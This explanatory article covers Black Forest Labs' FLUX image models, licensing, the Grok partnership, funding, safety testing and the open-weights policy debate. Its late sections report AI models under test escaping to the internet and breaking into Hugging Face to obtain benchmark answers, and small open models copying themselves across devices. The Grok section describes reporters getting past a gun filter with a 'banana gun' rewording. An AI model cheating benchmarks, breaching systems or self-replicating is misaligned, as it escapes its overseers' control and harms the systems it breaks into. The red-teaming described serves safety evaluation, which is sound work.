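FLUX.1 has 12 billion parameters, 50% more than the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model. Like that model, it is a transformer that works on compressed images and learns by rectified flow, the straight-line method of turning noise into an image. The company described the design in a few sentences at launch and promised a technical report. Ten months later, *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), which Rombach co-authored, described it more fully.

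The first part of the network processes text and image with separate weights, as Stable Diffusion 3 does. The network then joins the two into one sequence and passes it through 38 more blocks, which use the same weights for both. At the end it discards the text and decodes the image.

The team also trained a new autoencoder, which stores 16 numbers in each cell of the latent grid, where the original Stable Diffusion stored four. Batifol and colleagues compared autoencoders by compressing and rebuilding 4,096 photographs and measuring the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the rebuilt picture gets closer to the original. FLUX scored 31.1 decibels, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 29.6 and the original Stable Diffusion 25.0. FLUX's squared error was therefore roughly a quarter of the original Stable Diffusion's. Rombach and his coauthors had warned in 2021 that detail lost in the autoencoder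 could become a bottleneck, and the new one lost much less. However, a richer latent gives the second model more to learn.

Black Forest Labs announced that the two stronger versions of FLUX.1 beat Midjourney v6.0, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 Ultra on visual quality, prompt following, text rendering, variety and handling of different image sizes. *Out of the Black Forest* noted that these results came from the company's internal tests. According to Sifted's *German AI startup Black Forest Labs raises $300m Series B* (2025), outside experts at the time also thought the models set a new standard.

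### Three versions, three sets of terms

The company released FLUX.1 in three versions. Customers can use the best version, pro, only through an API run by the company or its partners. The company made the second, dev, from pro by guidance distillation, which trains a model to produce in one pass what ordinary guidance produces by combining two predictions. This roughly halves the computation. Rombach had helped develop the technique with Chenlin Meng and others before founding the company. The third version, schnell (German for "fast"), needs only a few steps per image.

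| Model | Weights | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Downloadable | Free, with rules against harmful uses |
| FLUX.1 pro | Closed | Paid, through an interface |
| FLUX.1 dev | Downloadable | Requires a separate agreement |
| FLUX.1 schnell | Downloadable | Free, under the Apache 2.0 licence |

Anyone could build a business on the original Stable Diffusion without paying its developers. With FLUX.1, Black Forest Labs gave away a fast model, let people experiment with a better one called dev, and kept the best for paying customers. "Open source is just a very good way of extending a funnel," Blattmann told Lazarus (2026), in *The AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe’s most valuable*. Hobbyists and developers download dev, adapt it and find uses for it. Blattmann recalled that, in the early days, people were already using their own adapted versions to place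 products in new scenes for marketing. A large company that wants to use dev in a product has to buy a licence.

Rombach told Lazarus that revenue was split roughly equally between usage-based products and conventional enterprise licences. The company wouldn't disclose the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how many paying customers the free models bring in. In October 2024 it released a faster closed model, FLUX1.1 pro, and Willison (2024) called the tiers a "potentially workable business model" in *Announcing FLUX1.1 [pro] and the BFL API*. That seems right, and more promising than Stability's position had been. A non-commercial licence is hard to enforce against someone running the model at home, but Black Forest Labs' most valuable buyers are large companies with legal departments, which have good reason to comply.

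The company's openness varies by tier. Schnell's licence is less restrictive than Stable Diffusion's was, because the Apache licence has no rules about harmful uses. Dev's is more restrictive than Stable Diffusion's, and since businesses can't use the model without permission, it is "open source" only in a loose sense. Pro is closed, so the launch argument that access brings transparency doesn't apply to it. The company also did not describe its training data at launch, whereas Rombach and Esser had identified the data for Stable Diffusion and listed the filters they applied.

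Rombach continued to argue publicly for openness. On the a16z podcast in August 2024, he discussed the benefits of releasing models and sharing research, and in 2025 he spoke on a panel called "Open Source is Europe's Best Bet in AI". But Blattmann gave the most specific explanation of how openness helps the business.

### FLUX in Grok

Two weeks after the launch, FLUX.1 reached a much larger audience through Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The company announced that it was "experimenting" with the model "in collaboration with Black Forest Labs". Paying subscribers to Musk's social network X could now ask Grok for pictures.

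Metz (2024) reported in *This tiny startup is helping Musk's Grok with image generation* that Grok users made images of Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and Elmo holding guns, and of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris smoking marijuana together. Journalists at NPR, the American public broadcaster, got Grok to produce what looked like security camera footage of people stuffing ballot boxes, a false story from the 2020 election. ChatGPT refused the same request. NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) notes that the pictures had signs of AI generation, such as garbled text, and that Grok struggled with Harris's face. Eddie Perez, a former director at Twitter, told NPR that anyone could fix such flaws with ordinary editing software before posting.

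The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, later gave Grok 60 prompts for questionable images about the election. Grok rejected none of them, according to Business Insider. In the organisation's tests that February, ChatGPT, Midjourney and the image generators from Microsoft and Stability had also failed at least some of the time.

Grok refused some sexual and gory requests, and it would not draw a Ku Klux Klan member with a gun, though it drew a Nazi. These limits changed within days. Users posted nude images on Wednesday that NPR could not reproduce on Thursday. By Friday, Grok had stopped drawing people with guns unless the user asked for a "model gun". When it suggested a "banana gun" instead, the reporters accepted and got images of realistic guns, some with a banana.

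Neither company explained who was responsible for which safeguards, and NPR could not tell whether X or Black Forest Labs was adding the restrictions. The public evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that Musk's side was responsible. Grok delivered the refusals in text, so at least some of the filtering happened in the chatbot. Fortune (2024) described the lack of substantial guardrails as deliberate and central to the product's appeal. When xAI replaced FLUX with its own image model, Aurora, that December, the new model seemed to have just as few restrictions, according to Heise's *xAI integrates new image generator Aurora into Grok*.

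Black Forest Labs still had some responsibility, because it had trained a model that could draw recognisable politicians and cartoon characters and had agreed to supply it to X. Its terms of service prohibited users from infringing intellectual property or passing off an image as a photograph of a real event. These terms left compliance to users, and NPR was able to make close likenesses of characters from *Finding Nemo* and *The Incredibles*. The company had promised two weeks earlier to build public trust in the safety of its models, but it did not respond to questions from either NPR or Metz.

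The partnership ended without a public explanation at the time. Heise could not determine its status when Aurora appeared. In April 2025, Sifted reported in a headline on its *Black Forest Labs* page that xAI was no longer working with the start-up.

### Editing pictures with FLUX.1 Kontext

The first FLUX models made pictures from text. FLUX.1 Kontext, which the company introduced in 2025, can also edit an existing picture according to a written instruction, such as "it's now snowing". It is difficult to change only what the user asked for and keep everything else the same, especially faces, over several rounds of editing.

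The autoencoder turns the original picture into latent pieces, and the model receives these alongside the noisy pieces of the new picture. Attention can then relate any part of the new picture to any part of the original. Each piece has three position numbers, which are $(0, h, w)$ for a piece of the new picture at height $h$ and width $w$, and $(1, h, w)$ for the corresponding piece of the original. The first number distinguishes the two pictures, and the other two show which places match. Batifol and colleagues also tried stacking the two pictures in the same grid cells, but this worked less well in early experiments. Putting the pieces in a sequence also allows the two pictures to differ in size.

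The team started from a finished FLUX.1 model and trained it on millions of examples, each with an original picture, an instruction and the desired result. They used the same objective as Stable Diffusion 3, except that the network also received the latent of the original picture. They added noise only to the desired picture, so the model always had a clean copy of the original. If there is no original, the model generates a picture from text alone.

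Without further training, such a model would need 50 to 250 guided evaluations per image. The team reduced that number for the pro version with latent adversarial distillation, which it had developed at Stability. Pro then took three to five seconds to produce a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image. The developers also trained the models to resist making child abuse material and sexual images of people without their consent, instead of relying only on a separate filter like the one users could remove from Stable Diffusion.

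To test Kontext, the team built KontextBench, a collection of 1,026 editing tasks based on 108 pictures, and asked people to compare the models' results. Kontext came first at local edits, changing text within pictures, and placing a given character in a new scene. It came second to OpenAI's gpt-image-1 at edits to the whole picture and to Runway's Gen-4 at copying a style. Faces drifted from the original more slowly over repeated edits with Kontext than with those two rivals, as measured by a face-recognition model. Kontext was up to ten times faster than gpt-image-1. The company designed the benchmark and ran the comparison itself, but it reported where Kontext lost and planned to publish the images from every model so that others could check.

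The paper also shows failures. Visible flaws could build up after six consecutive edits. When asked to move a cup of coffee to the left, the model added milk foam but did not move the cup.

Rombach later told Lazarus that Kontext was "the first model that was able to edit images and maintain character consistency". That claim goes further than the paper, in which Batifol and colleagues measured an improvement over competing models that could already do this to some degree.

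The team also became more cautious about its own measurements. While at Stability, Rombach and his colleagues had concluded that FID no longer tracked human preferences. At Black Forest Labs, the team argued that asking people which image they prefer was misleading too, because it favours oversaturated colours, blurred backgrounds and centred subjects. They called this look "bakeyness" and asked raters separately about realism, beauty, text and how well the image followed the prompt.

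FLUX.2 followed in late November 2025. Sifted reported that it accepts several pictures at once as well as text, so a user can combine elements from different images. The Kontext method could already do this in principle by giving each extra picture its own first position number, but the team had trained Kontext on one picture at a time and listed multiple inputs as future work.

### Meta's contract and the $300 million round

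Black Forest Labs kept growing after losing xAI. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta had signed a contract worth $140 million, with $35 million in the first year and $105 million in the second. The figures come from one unnamed person, and both companies declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Pay $140 Million to Use Black Forest Labs AI* (2025). Black Forest Labs later named Meta as a partner, which supports the existence of a deal but not its size. If the figures are right, the second year would bring in more than three times what the company raised in its seed round.

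On 1 December 2025 the company announced that it had raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion, including the new money. Salesforce Ventures led the round with AMP, the firm of Anjney Midha, who had been one of the Andreessen Horowitz partners behind the seed investment. Black Forest Labs' *Laying the Foundations for Visual Intelligence* (2025) also lists the chipmaker Nvidia and the design companies Canva and Figma as investors. Canva was also a customer. "More investors wanted to get involved than we could handle," Rombach told Handelsblatt, as quoted in GTAI's *German Start-Up Joins AI Elite*. The valuation was below the $4 billion discussed in Startbase's *From the idyllic Black Forest to the world's leading AI developers* before the deal.

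Total funding now exceeded $450 million. The seed round and the new funding account for $331 million, which leaves roughly $120 million from a round the company had not announced. Chowdhry (2025) reports in *Black Forest Labs* that Andreessen Horowitz also led that round. Rombach told Handelsblatt that the company had kept quiet to concentrate on building the business and its models.

Black Forest Labs had still not released the video generator it promised in August 2024. At the time of the December round, GTAI said the company planned to introduce a video function soon.

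The funding also makes Black Forest Labs less clearly a European alternative to the American giants. Its research team is German in origin, but American firms led every round whose leader is public, and its best-known customers include Meta, Microsoft and Adobe. Rombach told Lazarus in early 2026 that he wanted a sustainable company that would not be "too dependent on capital markets". Revenue from large technology companies helps reduce that dependence, but it makes the company rely on customers that can develop their own image models, as xAI did within four months of adopting FLUX.

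## World models and the public case for open AI, 2026

In 2026 Black Forest Labs began making models that handle video, sound and robot actions as well as images, which Rombach calls world models. That June he told G7 leaders that such models "understand and simulate our complex physical world", in a speech that Black Forest Labs published. The speech is also his fullest public argument for open models. He returned to the subject in September, when the heads of several larger AI companies were calling for slower development.

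### From images to actions

Rombach told the G7 that language is "a compressed, and ultimately limited, representation of the world", while his company's models learn from "thousands of years of video". Ben Brooks, who leads the company's public policy work, explained the practical aim in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an interview with the policy team of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the company. He expects visual models to provide simulated environments for AI agents and robots in the near term, and later to output actions instead of only the next frame of a video.

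A model that continues a video of a hand pushing a cup has to predict whether the cup will slide or tip over. A robot's control system has to make much the same prediction and also choose the movements that lead to the right outcome. Video is plentiful and recordings of robots at work are scarce, so developers hope that a model can learn most of the physics from video and need robot data only to learn the movements. But convincing video doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics.

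On 23 July 2026 Black Forest Labs (2026) announced FLUX 3, which it had trained jointly on images, video, audio and action prediction in a single architecture. The family includes a video model, almost two years after the company first promised one. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (Black Forest Labs, 2026) explains that images teach spatial detail, video teaches motion, and audio adds information about events and interactions, and it says this combination makes the generated images more realistic. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the model with the same model trained on images alone. The company instead compares Klein with other models, which differ in many other ways.

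The robotics work is at an early stage. Black Forest Labs has worked with the robotics company mimic on what it calls "video-action models", and has tested its latest models on production-line tasks at the carmaker Audi. 康 (2026), in *歐洲AI新創樂觀突圍 盼擺脫安全疑慮與美中差距*, mentions the Audi tests but gives no success rates and doesn't describe the tasks. The tests show that a large manufacturer is interested, but they don't establish that the robots work reliably.

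### Which models people can download

The company still lets anyone download its smaller models and sells access to its strongest ones. The table starts with FLUX.2 [dev], from late 2025, because it was part of the safety tests that Rombach cited to the G7.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Public download | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [dev] | November 2025 | 32 billion | Yes | Non-commercial |
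| FLUX.2 [klein] 9B | January 2026 | 9 billion | Yes | Non-commercial |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | January 2026 | 4 billion | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| FLUX 3 Image Klein | October 2026 | 5.6 billion | Yes | FLUX Kommunity License |
| FLUX 3.1 Image | December 2026 | Not given | None announced | Paid API, or a company licence for the weights |

FLUX 3 Image Klein can generate 4K images, edit one part of a picture without disturbing the rest, and place objects inside boxes that the user draws. The full FLUX 3 Image model can do the same, but it does not seem to be available for public download. Klein runs on some graphics cards with only 8 gigabytes of memory. Developers can download a base version to train further or a faster distilled version.

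In the company's internal tests, Klein scored 91 Elo points higher than FLUX.2 [klein] 9B at making images from text and 70 points higher at editing, with 38% fewer parameters. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn a difference in score $\Delta$ into an expected share of wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

On the usual scale, raters would prefer Klein's image to the older model's about 63% of the time for text prompts and 60% of the time for edits.

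FLUX 3.1 Image followed on 3 December. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), it ranks 14 places above FLUX 3 Image in outside ratings and makes an image in about three seconds, for 1.5 to 3 cents at the smallest size. Companies can license FLUX weights, adapt them to their own data and run them on their own servers.

Rombach told the G7 that openness lets businesses build their own systems "rather than renting them from a handful of companies". FLUX.2 [klein] 4B fits that description well, because the Apache licence lets a business keep using and changing the model without Black Forest Labs' permission. Customers of the FLUX 3.1 API are renting, while a business that licenses weights is partly independent, because it runs the model on its own machines but its right to use the model depends on a contract.

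The case for transparency is weaker. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry on FLUX.2 [dev] records that users must request access to the weights and that the index found no list of data sources. Outsiders can therefore study how the model behaves but can't check what data it was trained on. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) calls the company's approach "Open Core", which is more accurate than simply "open" because the company gives away some models and sells others.

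### The speech to the G7

Rombach spoke at the G7 meeting in Evian, France, in June 2026. AFP's *Europe risks ‘total irrelevance’ without sovereign tech* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended. Rombach introduced his company as a 90-person laboratory and predicted that visual models would soon be "critical economic infrastructure", alongside language models. He argued that if only a few firms control that infrastructure, everyone else depends on them. Open models, he said, reduce that dependence, let competitors build on existing work, and let outsiders inspect the technology.

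The point about dependence became more persuasive that month. AFP reports that Anthropic had withdrawn its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, after a White House order to keep them out of foreign hands. A European business that had built on them lost access, but it would have kept a model it had already downloaded.

Downloading a model still leaves some forms of dependence. CFG, in a submission on European open digital ecosystems, notes that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen dominate the open-weight field. Brooks accepts this and uses it to argue the company's case. He told a16zpolicy that models carry the values and flaws of their makers, citing DeepSeek's refusal to discuss Taiwan. If open models matter and most of them are Chinese, he argues, democracies need their own. This argument for supporting companies like Black Forest Labs also serves the company's commercial interests.

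The evidence on competition favours Rombach. A Mozilla report from September found open models gaining ground on cost, capability and adoption, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). His historical argument is less convincing. He credited "a culture of open innovation" with making AI possible and cited the paper that introduced the transformer. That paper is an example of open research, but a company can publish its methods and keep its trained weights private, so the example doesn't show that weights should be public.

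Rombach conceded that people can misuse or modify open models to make "unlawful and deeply harmful content", and that a model is difficult to withdraw after release. This is the central difficulty in his argument, because a European hospital or factory benefits from having a downloaded model that nobody can take away, but so does someone who uses it to make sexual images of a classmate.

He answered that technical safeguards and "targeted regulation" could manage the risk. He asked governments for safety tools and evaluation standards, and welcomed new legal strategies against sexual deepfakes in the United States, the European Union and Britain. Brooks supports rules that make developers disclose their risk assessments and tests, but objects to rules that fix an acceptable level of risk, because he thinks closed developers can meet them far more easily. He thinks restricting access to general-purpose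 technology should be a last resort.

In July 2025 Rombach also signed an open letter from European executives about the EU's AI Act, as DIGIT reported. *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (The Star, 2025) says the signatories asked for a two-year pause on obligations for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. They argued that companies needed clear and predictable rules, and the official guidance was late. But the obligations for general-purpose models include publishing a summary of the training data, which is the kind of transparency that FLUX lacks. The delay would therefore have postponed a rule that supports one of Rombach's arguments for openness, although supporting targeted rules is consistent with wanting broad ones delayed.

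### The claim of "over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities"

As evidence that safeguards work, Rombach told the G7 about tests of whether people could use open models to make sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. He said his company's latest models had shown "over 10 times fewer vulnerabilities" than those of "other Big Tech firms". The figure comes from Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe*, published in February 2026.

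Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside company, to test five FLUX.2 models before release: FLUX.2 [dev] and four versions of [klein]. Cinder ran the same evaluation on leading open models from other developers. The evaluation used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and some with uploaded pictures. Some prompts contained a direct request for prohibited content, while others disguised the request or were designed to assemble a prohibited image from harmless parts. Human labellers judged the results. For deepfakes, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable.

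The company uses several layers of safeguards. It filters pornographic material out of its training data and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, to remove known abuse images. Stable Diffusion's developers did not include this second step in their list of filters. After the main training, the company trains the model further to suppress certain content. Cinder tested versions from before and after this stage and found 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities in the later versions. The company also supplies filters, which the licences for its most capable open models require users to apply, and asks websites to take down abusive uses. ActiveFence, another testing firm, describes similar work in *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming*, in which the results of hundreds of prompts led to retraining.

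The study has several strengths: the company paid an outside firm, used human judges, tested the models before deciding whether to release them, and published an important limitation. But Rombach's summary was broader than the evidence. The large firms the company names are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Brooks describes the comparison as being with "big tech firms in China". A G7 leader could easily have thought Rombach also meant Google or Meta.

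The remaining risk is also hard to judge from the ratio, because Black Forest Labs published failure rates relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, and a tenth of a high rate can still be substantial. People who run a model at home can try as often as they like. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is then $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The company reports that ordinary moderation can remove nearly all the remaining failures, but moderation protects people only if whoever runs the model uses it.

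The most important limitation, which the company disclosed, is that Cinder did not measure what happens after someone modifies a model, for example with the kind of home-trained add-on behind many of the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make such changes harder, but Brooks acknowledges that someone with enough data, computing power and expertise can start to undo them. CFG is much more pessimistic. It says people can remove the safety guardrails of open models "with minimal effort" and that thousands of stripped versions are in circulation. A test of how much time and computing it takes to undo FLUX's safeguards would help settle the disagreement. Until someone publishes one, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Rombach's, namely that FLUX.2 as released is much safer in these two areas than several Chinese rivals.

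### The dispute over slowing down

The dispute in September 2026 was mainly about more powerful language models and agents. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test had found an unknown vulnerability, reached the open internet and broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Fortune explained that AI companies wanted government-backed guidance because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less cautious rivals. In early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026).

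Amodei then called on the whole industry to slow development of powerful models and accept better controls. He also proposed an exemption from antitrust law so leading developers could agree on safety measures, according to 金融界's *欧洲三家AI企业拒绝放缓开发，批美四巨头借安全担忧谋私利* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the dispute. Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the pace needed some control. The French company Mistral accused established firms of using safety concerns to protect their market position. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it was time to speed up.

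Brooks, speaking for Black Forest Labs, said that arbitrary thresholds separating large laboratories from newcomers would hold back open innovation at or near the frontier. He objected to one way of writing the rules, which is a narrower position than Delangue's call to accelerate.

Rombach gave his view in an interview with AFP later that month. According to 15min's *Startuolis*, he wanted Europe to be more optimistic about AI despite the warnings, because otherwise it risked falling further behind. In *德國AI新創籲歐洲樂觀迎發展 開放模型兼顧安全與創新*, a Chinese-language summary of the interview, 葉 (2026) reports that Rombach considered open weights more transparent and safer. He said that a technology this important would be hard to supervise if a few companies controlled it, and called such control fundamentally wrong. He also said that stupidity was the main thing that could destroy humanity.

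His economic argument has support, though Europe's attitude doesn't seem to be the only problem. Rombach said that developing leading models requires speed, which takes money and computing power. Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE told AFP that access to capital was Europe's biggest obstacle, since most European companies rely on cautious bank lending. Black Forest Labs' history fits this explanation, since American investors led its known funding rounds. More optimism might encourage European investors but wouldn't by itself supply the capital.

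Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Rules written around the largest laboratories could protect those laboratories from competition, and a company that sells open models gains if governments do not restrict them. On 18 September plaintiffs in California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that their moves towards a slowdown were an illegal agreement. The concern about how companies coordinate is legitimate, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

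Researchers with less at stake commercially were more measured. Nine of them, including Rombach's former supervisor Björn Ommer, responded to Amodei's proposal in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026). The Science Media Center Germany, which collected the responses, wrote in its summary that the researchers favoured regulation and evaluation and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

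### Do open weights carry more risk?

In October Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international business, made the simplest case against open models when he told Bloomberg TV, "By definition, there's more risk with them" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). Amodei's position is narrower. He wrote in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

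Princen's claim holds for open and closed releases of the same model, because publishing the weights lets people remove filters and retrain the model, and prevents the developer from correcting a mistake in every copy. But it doesn't hold across different models. A small open image generator is unlikely to be more dangerous than a closed system that can break into computer networks. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and keeping their weights private did not prevent the attack.

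Constantin cites two pieces of evidence for the worry. The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, refused none of its tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology, while Anthropic's Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the benchmark. This shows a large gap between the two developers' safeguards, but not that openness caused it, since the developer of an open model can train it to refuse, as Black Forest Labs has done for images. Anthropic's researchers also got small models to copy themselves across cheap Android TV boxes. They tested only open models, so the experiment doesn't compare open models with closed ones. It does illustrate a relevant difference between them, because a model can copy itself only if it has access to its own weights. Constantin also notes that Anthropic had a commercial interest in the question, as it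 was preparing to list its shares and faced new competition from Mistral's open models.

Rombach's claim that openness improves safety is strongest for finding problems. Cinder could run the same tests on Alibaba's and Tencent's models because those models were available to outsiders. SaferAI's finding about GLM-5.2 also came from outside scrutiny. But finding a flaw doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones.

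Amodei and Rombach both accept that many open models do more good than harm, and both see a role for government. They would probably disagree over who decides that a capability is too dangerous to release, and where to set the threshold. Brooks is right that a badly chosen threshold could shut out small companies for no benefit. But disclosure alone may not be enough for a model with severe risks, because it may be too late to recall the weights by the time the public reads the test results.

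Rombach does not appear to have discussed loss of control over AI in any detail. In the G7 speech he dealt with harmful content and the difficulty of withdrawing models. His remark about stupidity suggests that he worries more about human error than about AI systems acting against people's wishes, though carelessness could also lead people to build a system they can't control. He had little reason to address this when his models only made pictures, but he has more now that FLUX 3 predicts actions for robots and Brooks expects such models to work in what he calls "high-stakes systems".
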